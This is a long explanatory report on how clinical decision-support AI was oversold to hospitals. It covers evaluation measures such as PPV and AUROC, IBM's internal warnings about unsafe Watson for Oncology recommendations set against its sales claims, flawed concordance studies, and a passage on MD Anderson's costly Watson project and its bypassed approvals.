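# How oversold clinical AI reached patients: sales pressure, weak testing and internal warnings that did not stop it

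## What are these systems, and how should a hospital know whether one works?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians a risk score, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. It often runs inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores a hospital's patient records, and the EHR vendor may supply the prediction models too. Since the 2010s, hospitals have bought, and used in patient care, several systems that staff, customers or later outside tests found unsafe, inaccurate or unready. The best-documented cases are IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, and a sepsis prediction model from Epic, the leading US EHR vendor.

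These tools are now common in US hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 70% used AI to predict risks for inpatients and 41% used it to recommend treatments. Of the hospitals with predictive models, 74% got at least some of them from their EHR vendor.

A treatment recommender takes the facts of one case, such as a cancer patient's age, the type and stage of the tumour, and the drugs already tried, and returns a list of treatments. The doctor decides whether to follow the advice. A sepsis alert runs automatically. The software checks each patient's vital signs and laboratory results as they arrive, combines them into a score, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold.

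Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's own tissues and organs. At least 1.7 million adults in the United States develop it each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or leave for hospice care, according to *About Sepsis* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). WHO's *Sepsis* (2024) puts deaths worldwide at 11 million, a fifth of all deaths. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 7.6% rise in mortality for every hour that proper treatment is delayed after blood pressure falls. The early signs, such as fever, a fast pulse or confusion, also appear in many patients who do not have sepsis. An automatic alarm is therefore appealing, but a false alarm takes up a clinician's time and may lead to antibiotics the patient did not need. Those antibiotics can cause severe allergic reactions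 or dangerous gut infections, and they contribute to drug resistance.

### Who takes part in a sale

The vendor's executives answer for revenue and growth, and its sales staff for signed contracts. Neither job depends on knowing how a model will perform at the next hospital. The vendor's clinical reviewers, doctors and nurses who check the output against medical practice, want the advice to be right. They are well placed to notice when it is wrong, but they do not normally decide whether the product ships. (These are the interests that come with the jobs. Individuals differ.)

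Hospital leaders have several aims. The survey behind *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* asked US health systems to rank six: patient safety and quality, the burden on caregivers, finances, efficiency, patient experience, and market share. A model that does nothing for patients could still look like a success if judged by market share. Conversely, *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, a syllabus from four professional societies, warns purchasers that some algorithms help patients but lose the institution money.

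The IT department wants software that installs cleanly and does not disrupt the EHR, which favours whatever the EHR vendor already offers. Data scientists, if the hospital employs any, want outcome data and enough access to the model to test it. Bedside staff want alerts worth answering. They have to deal with the false alarms but seldom sign the contracts, so the people best able to see a model fail mostly cannot stop its use.

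### Four measures, on 1,000 invented patients

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis alert on 1,000 inpatients, of whom 50 develop sepsis.

| | Develop sepsis | Do not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag (760 of 950, also 80%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition (40 of 230, or 17%). A vendor could truthfully advertise 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for an alert that is wrong about five times in six.

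Sensitivity and specificity are calculated among patients whose outcome is already known, but clinicians at the bedside don't yet know the outcome. PPV is calculated among patients who triggered an alert, and for that reason *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls it more clinically relevant. PPV also depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients developed sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 16 true alerts and 196 false ones, a PPV below 8%. The paper's own example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, it flagged 578, of whom 414 had cancer, a PPV of 72%. The PPV was this high even though specificity was only 64%, lower than the invented alert's, because nearly half the women had cancer.

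Vendors and researchers most often quote the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The 50 patients with sepsis and the 950 without make 47,500 possible pairs, and an AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the model scored the patient with sepsis higher in 40,375 of them. AUROC does not depend on where the hospital sets the threshold, so a hospital cannot use it to work out how many alerts a ward will get or how many of them will be false.

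The AUROC also does not measure whether the predicted risks are the right size. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay the same, but doctors following the model would advise against extensive surgery for women who almost certainly have cancer. The real ADNEX had an excellent AUROC of 0.91, yet there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. They say no AUROC is high enough to make a model "useful".

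Whether the invented alert is useful depends on how many false alarms clinicians would accept to catch one case. It raises 190 false alarms for 40 true ones, or 4.75 each. The alert helps if they would accept up to nine, but the ward is better off without it if they would accept no more than four. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which counts the true positives and subtracts the false ones, weighted by how much harm each does. Accuracy is a poor substitute, because the invented alert correctly classifies 800 of the 1,000 patients, while a model that never flagged anybody would correctly classify 950.

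These measures work poorly for systems that recommend treatments, because nobody can check how a patient would have done on a different drug. Makers tend to report concordance, which is how often a system's recommendation matches the choice of a group of doctors. High concordance shows that the software makes similar choices to those doctors, but it is not evidence that patients do better with it.

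### From development data to monitoring

A prediction model is built from development data, which are past patients' records. Each record has a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. For sepsis, the label might be a billing code or a rule applied to laboratory results, either of which only stands in for the disease. *Sepsis Definitions* quotes the 2016 international definition, which acknowledges that "no simple and unambiguous clinical criteria" single out a septic patient. Two sepsis models with different labels therefore predict somewhat different things, so a hospital cannot compare their AUROCs directly.

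The maker then tests the model, and almost any model does well on the records it learned from. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, show how misleading this can be. They took records of 20,207 trauma patients from a clinical trial and built models to predict death in hospital, using four real predictors and ten of pure noise. The model built on all the data had an AUROC of 0.815. They then built models on random subsets of the patients, 500 for each sample size, and tested each model on the same patients it had learned from. With small samples, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to almost 1 because the models had fitted chance patterns in the data.

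A careful developer corrects for this by testing the model on patients held back from development, or by rebuilding it many times on resampled data. Both methods are respectable, but Collins and colleagues warn that a developer who splits the data randomly can keep re-splitting it until the result looks good. The held-back patients also come from the same hospitals as the patients used in development, with the same habits of testing and recording.

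External validation tests a finished model on patients from places or periods not used to build it, and is best done by people independent of the maker. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call it "important but often neglected". Models usually perform worse in this test. Papareddy and colleagues report that a sepsis alert called TREWS had an AUROC of 0.97 in its developers' own data and 0.88, with a PPV of about 27%, when five hospitals used it on new patients. That drop in AUROC is fairly mild. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, describe models for antipsychotic treatment that did well on the patients they were built on and hardly better than chance on others.

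One good external result does not show that a system will work at the next hospital, which may have sicker patients or slower laboratories. Collins and colleagues dislike the word "validated" because buyers can take it as approval, when it means only that somebody ran a test.

This is the reason for a silent run, a trial period in which a model scores live patients but clinicians do not see the scores. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities* describes a silent run of software that reads chest X-rays at a hospital in England's National Health Service. Radiologists worked as usual without seeing the software's output. Staff reviewed the output afterwards and used what they found to configure the software and write the safety case. A silent run is cheap and puts no patient at risk, and it exposes mundane problems that don't show up in old data, such as a laboratory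 value that reaches the record an hour too late to be useful.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported AUROC and similar statistics, but far fewer checked the output against what was happening to the patients. No formal guidelines exist for running silent trials. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review, would like them to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

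An alert can be accurate without benefiting patients. It doesn't help if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics, or if nurses have learned to dismiss it. To find out whether a tool helps, a hospital needs to compare patients treated with it to similar patients treated without it, ideally assigned at random. In one study of TREWS, a sepsis alert system, patients got treatment sooner when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. But the study had no group without TREWS, and clinicians who respond quickly to alerts may also be faster at treating patients in general.

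Such trials are rare. Of 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared, 34 had a registered trial and 3 were tested on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found 86 randomised trials of clinical AI, 81% of which had a positive main result. These results are encouraging for the products that someone chose to test in a trial, but they don't show whether other products work.

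Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional randomised trials are the wrong tool because they can take years, and by the time the results are out, the model has been updated and medical practice has moved on. They propose faster trials that adapt as they go. Their objection is weaker for a product that a vendor ships in much the same form to hundreds of hospitals, because a single trial could inform all of them.

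Monitoring is the last stage and has no end date. Patients, coding habits and even disease definitions change, as the definition of sepsis did in 2016. If a useful alert prompts early treatment and the patients recover, a model retrained on their records may also classify dangerous signs as harmless. Fosset and colleagues want hospitals to track the model's statistics and patients' outcomes separately, because staff can stop acting on an alert even when its accuracy has not changed. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* concludes that there is little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor and retire models in practice.

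### Five ways an internal evaluation can fail

An internal evaluation is any test or review of a system by the company that makes it or the hospital that uses it. When a bad product reaches patients, "they knew" and "nobody checked" are different accusations, and other explanations are possible.

| What goes wrong | Evidence that would show it | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody runs an evaluation | Project plans and budgets with no test in them; accounts from the staff who would have run it | A local test as a condition of purchase |
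| Those who hold the results keep them back | The dated results, and a record of who received them | A contractual right to see them, or publication |
| Sales claims contradict the results | The internal finding next to the sales material of the same date | Sign-off on claims by the people who ran the test; penalties for false ones |
| Managers bypass the approval process | The written rules, and a purchase file that lacks the required steps | No payment until the reviewing committee has signed |
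| Someone with authority overrules the finding | Minutes or emails showing what that person knew and decided | Written reasons, and a route of appeal outside the chain of command |

A missing evaluation doesn't always mean that someone acted in bad faith. Hospital staff in the European study *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* reported that they were unsure what testing the rules allowed. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* notes that buying an algorithm without checking whether it is valid or fits the hospital can itself add safety risks. More testing would close that gap, but it would not help at a company whose reviewers had already found and recorded the fault.

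Overruling is the hardest of the five to judge. Reviewers can be wrong, and an executive who investigates a warning and goes ahead for stated reasons has acted differently from one who buries it. Only records from the time can show which happened, and outsiders usually have much less evidence. A hospital that asks a vendor for test results and gets none cannot tell whether the vendor never ran the test or ran it and disliked the results.

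## What did IBM know about Watson for Oncology while it was selling it?

On June 26 and July 27, 2017, Andrew Norden, an oncologist and the deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, gave presentations on the faults of Watson for Oncology. According to his slides, company specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The health news outlet STAT revealed the slides a year later in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), though its reporters saw only portions of the two decks. IBM was selling the product to hospitals around the world throughout this period.

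### How the product worked

In 2012 IBM made a deal for doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK), a leading cancer hospital in New York, to train the software. An earlier STAT investigation, from September 2017, described the resulting product. Scientific American republished it as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. A hospital entered a patient's details, by hand or through a link to the EHR, and the software returned a list of treatments, with the top recommendation in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, one of two US hospitals using the product at the time, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in cases and then clicked "Ask Watson".

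The colours reflected the opinions of about two dozen MSK doctors. STAT's reporters watched three of them train the software on bladder cancer with five IBM engineers. The group had to decide whether Watson should recommend removing the bladder when the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said the operation seldom cured such patients. The radiation oncologist complained that there was too little evidence to know which treatments belonged in green, but they had to choose anyway. The training included no information on whether patients lived longer on one treatment than on another.

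Watson's training determined its recommendation, and the software then searched the literature, some of which MSK had selected, for studies to display beside it. This probably explains a mismatch that puzzled Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea. Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only when it had, and the study Watson displayed in support had tested the drug in patients whose cancer had spread there. A cancer doctor writing on the blog Science-Based Medicine called this kind of system self-reinforcing, since doctors who choose the treatments will tend to choose papers that favour them.

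The design has a reasonable defence. Andrew Seidman, one of MSK's lead trainers, told STAT that the hospital's bias was "very unapologetic", because long experience was the next best thing to randomised trials. He wanted doctors who rarely see a particular cancer to benefit from that experience. A small hospital might sensibly pay for a second opinion from MSK, provided it knows that is what it is buying.

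### What IBM told buyers

Many buyers did not know this. An IBM sales representative said that Watson could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. When STAT asked Deborah DiSanzo, the general manager of Watson Health, whether relying on MSK skewed the advice, she answered, "The bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have." IBM later said she had been talking about Watson in general. *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care*, published in the oncology trade paper The ASCO Post in June 2017, gave much the same picture, describing a system that searches huge amounts of medical literature to prioritise treatments for a specific patient.

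Customers passed this on. A senior lung cancer doctor at Jupiter said the hospital told patients, wrongly, that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". Robert Garrett, chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey, which was using a version of the product, mistakenly believed that Watson's database showed how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best.

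IBM badly needed Watson to succeed. By September 2017 the company's revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row, and in the latest quarter revenue from the division built around Watson had fallen too. A separate Watson project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had collapsed that February. IBM regarded health care as a $200 billion market and employed 7,000 people in Watson Health. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought, and sometimes also paid consulting costs.

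Those fees were small for IBM. By July 2018 it counted 84,000 patients across its oncology and genomics products, which at the quoted prices comes to between $17 million and $84 million over several years. The larger risk was to Watson's reputation. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor and author of a book on medical AI, told STAT in 2017 that a clinical trial showing only a marginal benefit would be "really bad news to the whole IBM".

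### What Norden told the managers

In his slides, Norden blamed much of the trouble on how the software was trained. MSK doctors had invented patients, called "synthetic" cases, and one or two doctors per type of cancer had taught the software what to recommend for them. Nobody had consulted a statistician about how many cases were needed, and the number ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer among the eight cancers listed in the July slides.

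A few hundred cases can cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations of patient attributes that could affect treatment. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) describes a breast cancer module with 270 such attributes, including other illnesses, genetic results and earlier therapy.

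MSK defended the invented cases, saying that it had first used historical patients, in 2014, and that IBM then judged synthetic ones more suitable. Old records show what doctors did under old standards, and oncology changes fast. Mark Kris, MSK's lead trainer, had told STAT in 2017 that guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week. This is a fair reason for not copying old decisions, but the finished system still needed to be tested on real patients. Jonathan Chen, a medical informatics researcher at Stanford, told STAT that he would want proof that the invented cases represented real ones.

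The slides also included a case in which Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal haemorrhage, and its label carries a boxed warning, the most serious kind in the US, against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. MSK said it believed that the case came from IBM's system testing and that no real patient received the advice.

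According to the slides, some recommendations differed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a standard reference for cancer treatment. Customers were complaining loudly. A doctor at Jupiter told IBM executives that the product was "a piece of s—" and unusable for most cases. The doctor said the hospital had "bought it for marketing" and in the hope that IBM would achieve its vision. IBM employees, including developers and oncologists, had confided to Norden that the product was "very limited".

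IBM's public statements from the same period look very different.

| Subject | What IBM said publicly | Norden's slides, June and July 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Product information, February 2017: Watson draws on "thousands of historical cases". John Kelly, senior vice president, about May 2018: it has "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data" | Invented cases, at most 635 for any of the eight cancers listed |
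| Customers | DiSanzo, June 2017: if she took it away, "I'd have a revolt" | Doctors at hospitals that promoted the product found it of no use in treating patients |
| Studies | Press release, June 2017: Watson matched specialists "in up to 96% of cases" | Studies "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely" |

STAT reported that the slides circulated widely among Watson Health's management, so the warnings reached the people in charge of the product. It is less clear what any particular executive knew. DiSanzo ran the division, but her June interview may have come before the first presentation. Kelly sat above the division, and nothing in STAT's account shows that he saw the slides. His remark about MSK's data was still wrong, and he made it about ten months after the July presentation. No published minutes or emails show what managers decided after hearing Norden, or why.

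IBM did change the product. In July 2018 it told STAT that it had issued 11 software releases in the previous year and had added national guidelines for cancers ranging from colon to liver. Norden had proposed building the recommendations on standard guidelines, adapting them to each country and labeling MSK's own preferences as such. Norden had also proposed adding cases, with a statistician setting the minimum number. STAT could not establish whether IBM had carried out either proposal. Suwanvecho and colleagues, several of whom worked for IBM, wrote in 2021 that the software incorporated NCCN guidelines, but still described training cases as its source of "ground truth".

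In the slides, Norden suggested that Cota, a cancer data company already working with IBM, could supply the real-world evidence that Watson lacked. He left IBM in August 2017 to join Cota. His connection to the company is some reason to be cautious about the remedies he proposed, but much less reason to doubt the complaints he reported, which came from customers and colleagues.

### Selling without a trial

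As of September 2017, IBM had run no clinical trial of Watson for Oncology and had not opened it to review by outside scientists. Neither the United States nor South Korea required a trial before sale. In his June slides, Norden predicted that sophisticated customers would want prospective evidence of better compliance with guidelines, lower costs or higher quality. He wrote that the system "as currently designed is unlikely to impact any of the above". He warned that a rigorous study at that point "could be embarrassing at best and have serious adverse business consequences at worst".

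In public he argued that no trial was necessary. "Has there ever been a randomized trial of parachutes for paratroopers?" he asked STAT, in an interview published weeks after he left IBM. He called it a "no-brainer" to use the best information in medical decisions, and pointed out that doctors accept many practices that no randomised trial supports.

The last point is true, but the parachute comparison fails. A paratrooper without a parachute almost certainly dies, so the benefit is obvious without an experiment, whereas a cancer patient without Watson still has a doctor to choose a treatment. Adding the software would help modestly at best and could do harm, and trials are designed to measure effects of that kind. Norden himself had told IBM's managers that he did not expect the current version to improve care.

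His two positions do not quite contradict each other. He may have believed in the idea but thought the 2017 version was poor, and he did tell STAT that no such system was ready for use without expert human oversight. A developer can also have good scientific reasons to fix known faults before an expensive trial. But the risks he named in the passage STAT quoted were embarrassment and lost business, and hospitals were meanwhile using the product to treat patients.

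### What the agreement figures were worth

IBM had concordance studies instead of a trial. Most compared Watson's choices with those of a tumour board, a panel of specialists who meet to agree on each patient's treatment. When STAT first investigated, the only studies were conference abstracts. All but one came from a paying customer or had IBM staff among the authors, or both.

The "up to 96%" in the table comes from IBM's *At ASCO 2017 Clinicians Present New Evidence about Watson Cognitive Technology* (2017) and was the highest of several results. *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, Norden's post on IBM's blog that summer, gave a fuller list. The 96% was for lung cancer at Manipal hospital in Bangalore, where agreement was 93% for rectal cancer and 81% for colon cancer. Bumrungrad hospital in Bangkok reported 83% overall. Gil Medical Center in South Korea reported 73% for high-risk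 colon cancer and 49% for certain stomach cancers, which Norden attributed to local guidelines and drug availability. He wrote that Watson agreed with experts "in the vast majority of cases". His slides from those months include the remark that such studies were unlikely to produce negative findings.

*Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), a peer-reviewed paper from Manipal, is an example of a study built that way. It reported 93% agreement between Watson and the hospital's tumour board over 638 breast cancers. Of the eleven authors, six worked at the hospital and four, including Norden, were current or retired IBM staff. The board had treated the patients between 2014 and 2016, whereas Watson produced its recommendations in 2016, when newer treatments were available. To allow for this, the researchers asked the board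 to review every case where it had disagreed with Watson, without showing it Watson's recommendation.

Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, pointed out that the board never reconsidered the cases in which it had agreed with Watson, so the second round could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Before that round, agreement was 73%. Coiera also objected that the researchers counted as a match any treatment Watson either recommended or listed under "for consideration", without reporting how long that list was.

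| Agreement in 638 breast cancers | Watson's "recommended" treatments only | Including "for consideration" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First comparison | 46% | 73% |
| After the board reconsidered only the disagreements | 62% | 93% |

So about 127 of roughly 172 disagreements became agreements. Many of these changes may have been sound, since medicine had advanced. But if the board had also reconsidered the 466 original agreements and decided against Watson's advice in a tenth of them, the agreement rate would have been about 86% instead of 93%. Coiera also noted that two doctors had read each patient's record and entered the data for Watson, and that nobody checked whether they would have entered the same case in the same way. The doctors' skill may account for some of Watson's apparent performance.

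Later reviews also found much higher agreement under a loose definition than under a strict one. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies. Doctors' choices agreed with Watson's in 82% of cases when treatments marked "for consideration" counted as agreement, and in 53% when only recommended treatments counted, though the second figure includes one more study. Among the 1,738 patients with a full breakdown, doctors chose a treatment Watson marked as not recommended in nearly 10% of cases, and one it did not list in another 6%.

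*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 Watson studies from five countries. Agreement ranged from 12% for stomach cancer to 96% for ovarian cancer, though both figures come from a single Chinese study and are based on few patients (5 of 42 and 23 of 24). Local circumstances explain much of the spread. In South Korea, agreement on metastatic colorectal cancer fell from 64% to 20% after the national insurer began paying for biologic drugs, because Watson kept favouring the older regimens. Some of the disagreements also support Norden's complaint about guidelines. In a study of 1,977 Chinese breast cancer patients, where agreement was 56%, clinicians attributed a third of the mismatches to Watson's departure from NCCN guidelines.

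The lowest agreement rate that STAT reported in 2017 came from Denmark, where oncologists at Rigshospitalet, the country's leading hospital, tried the system and agreed with it in only about 33% of cases. They told IBM that it put too much weight on American studies and too little on large European and international ones. The hospital dropped the project and never published the study, so outsiders cannot check the method, and a low score does not prove that the Danish doctors were right and Watson wrong. The trial still worked as a purchasing test, because the hospital learned before buying that the product did not fit its own practice.

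Even if Watson did agree with doctors in 96% of cases, that would not show that it helped patients. If the software always gives the answer the doctors have already reached, it may save them time, but it doesn't change the treatment. Watson can improve treatment only when it disagrees with a doctor, the doctor changes course and the patient does better, yet a concordance study counts every such case as a failure. Vincent The, of a Dutch company working with IBM to introduce Watson, told STAT that his firm had no interest in concordance. It wanted to know "whether the system will challenge us in our thinking", and he said the product was not yet good enough.

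A few studies did look at survival. In two studies of colorectal cancer, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived longer, and in a study of stomach cancer they survived 30 months on average, compared with 16 for the rest. Watson probably did not cause these large differences. In several studies, doctors departed from its advice more often when patients were old or frail or had advanced disease, and such patients tend to die sooner whatever the treatment. Wu and colleagues raise this problem for one of the colorectal studies.

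The most informative test came from Bangkok, and IBM paid for it. Suwanvecho and colleagues paired 313 treatments that doctors had prescribed in 2017 or 2018, without seeing Watson's advice, with Watson's green option for the same patient. Where the two differed, a panel of experienced oncologists judged both without knowing which was which. They found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 pairs (24%) and the doctor's in 47 (15%). In 32 other pairs they found both acceptable but preferred one, choosing Watson's 18 times.

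The design had biases in both directions. The panel came from the same hospital as the doctors and defined "acceptable" as following that hospital's practice, which favoured the doctors. The researchers also left out cases in which Watson's options were unavailable in Thailand, which favoured Watson. Norden cited "multiple examples" without saying out of how many cases, and this study provides a total, though only for one hospital and four kinds of cancer. The rejected options again included bevacizumab, for a patient with advanced lung cancer whom the panel considered at risk of bleeding. In another lung cancer case, the panel preferred Watson's regimen, which also included bevacizumab, to the radiotherapy the patient had received.

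### Satisfied users and the question of harm

Some doctors valued the product. At Manipal, S.P. Somashekhar, the lead author of the breast cancer paper, said that for every case his tumour board discussed, there were five it had no time for, and that Watson gave an answer in seconds. Uhn Lee, who ran the Watson programme at Gil Medical Center, said patients went home with a packet of options and articles, and junior doctors could use the data on the screen to contradict their seniors. Suwanvecho and colleagues cite a study of complex breast cancers in which Watson's advice changed 5% of treatment decisions and adherence to guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. This is better evidence than concordance because it measures changes in what doctors did, but it does not measure how patients fared.

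MSK's main defence was that the treating doctor always makes the decision. This protects patients only if the doctor can recognise bad advice. At a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at Bumrungrad and whose company owned most of the Mongolian hospital. Chen considered this a great success. He may have been right, since a generalist with little cancer training could easily do worse than Watson. But a generalist is also less likely to catch a mistake like the one with bevacizumab. In a small US study that Wu and colleagues include, doctors new to breast cancer agreed with Watson 63% of the time on their own and 88% after seeing its advice, while breast cancer specialists agreed 81% of the time both before and after.

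STAT found no mention of patient harm in the slides. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, wrote that "no patients were harmed", and Healthcare Dive attributed to STAT the claim that no patients had died, but STAT had reported neither. In 2017 IBM's executives said they were pursuing studies of Watson's effect on doctors and patients but had completed none. Without such studies, harm would be very hard to detect, because cancer patients can do badly even on the right regimen.

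MSK had its own stake in the product. It alone trained Watson, and IBM used its name to sell the software. STAT did not say how much IBM paid the hospital. It reported that in November 2017 MSK hired Cota, the company Norden had joined, to help analyse its patient records, and received shares in Cota as part of the deal. Cota and IBM were then developing a joint product that used Watson. MSK therefore had a financial interest in one of IBM's business partners when it assured the public in 2018 that Watson for Oncology "provides safe treatment options". Its spokeswoman also said that the critical slides reflected "the robust nature of the process" of building and deploying the tool.

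Morris quotes IBM's reply to the 2018 story as "it's not an accurate or timely representation". The company pointed to its software updates and to 230 hospitals using its oncology and genomics products, and said the 84,000 patients were almost double the number at the end of 2017. IBM offered this as a sign of success, but it also means that nearly half of those patients came after Norden's warnings. Gizmodo recalled that within days of one of Norden's presentations, IBM had arranged for it to interview an oncologist at Jupiter, who neither strongly praised nor harshly criticized the product.

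By 2018 more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had stopped or cut back their Watson cancer projects, according to the trade magazine MM+M. In early 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that IBM was exploring a sale of Watson Health, which brought in nearly $1 billion in revenue but made no profit. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. It is unclear when the last hospital stopped using Watson for Oncology.

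## How did MD Anderson spend $62 million on a Watson project that never treated patients?

In June 2012, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas (UT) System, hired IBM to help it build a cancer adviser called the Oncology Expert Advisor. It ran on IBM's Watson technology but was a separate product from Watson for Oncology, and MD Anderson would have owned it. The hospital had paid outside firms $62.1 million by the time IBM ended its support on September 1, 2016. That autumn, the UT System's auditors examined how the hospital had bought the work. The University of Texas System Audit Office's *Annual Audit Report Fiscal Year 2017* (2017) dates their special review to January 31, 2017.

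IBM received about $39 million. The consulting firm PwC, whose work included a business plan for the product, received more than $21 million according to the trade magazine CIO, or nearly $23 million according to Ars Technica. The $62 million excludes staff time and the hospital's own computing costs, according to *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### Whether it ever treated a patient

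MD Anderson wanted the Advisor to help cancer doctors outside the large specialist centres. The software would use a patient's record, medical literature and research data to suggest treatments and match the patient with clinical trials. Lynda Chin, who chaired MD Anderson's department of genomic medicine, led the project. *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (McCallion, 2017) quotes the auditors' summary of her ultimate goal as "to elevate the standard of cancer care world-wide". The first version covered one disease, myelodysplastic syndrome, in which the bone marrow makes too few healthy blood cells. The team added five types of leukaemia after eight months, and lung cancer about two years later.

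Doctors did try Watson. Minutes of the University of Texas System (2014) record that MD Anderson and IBM launched the leukaemia version for "live system testing and clinical evaluation" on October 1, 2013. They announced their collaboration at a news conference later that month (The Texas Tribune, 2013). The Texas Medical Center (2014) ran a photograph of Courtney DiNardo, a leukaemia specialist, with a caption about her using Watson "while consulting with patients and colleagues".

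So Watson's suggestions may have been on the screen during some real appointments, but a caption can't show whether they changed anyone's treatment. The auditors found that, as of September 2016, the system was "not in clinical use" and no other hospital had piloted it. IBM and the university had agreed that it was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use" and that doctors must not treat patients with it.

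### How the spending grew

Several groups with reasons to refuse a hospital purchase of this size normally review it first. The purchasing office wants competing bids, the IT department checks whether the software will work with the hospital's other systems, and finance staff weigh it against other uses for the money. At a public university, the governing board also approves the largest contracts. None of these groups resisted the Advisor, or at least not enough to slow the spending.

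MD Anderson ordered the first work from IBM under a master agreement, in effect since 2004, that the UT System had negotiated for all its institutions. In February 2013 the hospital asked the Board of Regents, which governs the UT System, to approve an increase in the contract from about $2.5 million to $16.4 million. The University of Texas System Board of Regents' *Consent Agenda* (2013) lists the request as item 54. A consent agenda groups items that a board expects to pass without debate, and this one also included two mobile-phone antenna licences and a list of emeritus titles. If the pilot became a working service and MD Anderson chose not to run the system itself, it would owe IBM about a third of the value it gained from Watson, and at least $450,000 a month.

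A year later the hospital wanted up to $15 million more for an outside firm to test whether community practices could and would use the Advisor. This request did go to a committee, which scheduled eleven minutes for it, according to the University of Texas System Board of Regents' *Health Affairs Committee* (2014) papers. The chancellor, three executive vice chancellors and MD Anderson's president, Ronald DePinho, recommended approval. The background paper described the initial results of four months of live testing as "positive" and the tool's feasibility as proven, but it contained no figures. The Regents approved the money.

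These records show that the Regents approved up to $31.4 million in those two votes, about half of the $62.1 million total, although CIO reported that the hospital spent almost all of it without board approval. But IBM alone received more than twice the $16.4 million cap. Unless the Regents raised the cap again, most of the money paid to IBM never came before them.

The hospital extended the IBM contract 12 times, and auditors found that some fees were just below the amount that would have required the Regents' approval, according to Ars Technica. The 2013 agenda shows how such limits are supposed to work. UT San Antonio asked for approval because its cumulative payments to one software firm were about to pass $1 million. A limit like that protects the university only if somebody tracks the total. A hospital that extends a contract a dozen times may never decide whether the whole project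 is worth $39 million, because each extension covers only the next few months of work.

The auditors also reviewed six purchases, totaling $51.4 million, that MD Anderson had made without competition. Two lacked formal justification and approval as exclusive purchases, the category for work that only one supplier can do. An exclusive purchase was easy to justify for Watson, which only IBM sold, but would have been much harder to justify for PwC's work on business planning and connecting databases, which many other firms could have done.

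Chin signed one change order without the authority to do so. She told Xconomy that this was "genuinely a mistake" and that the team had quickly corrected it. Her interview, *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, is the fullest reply to the audit from anyone involved.

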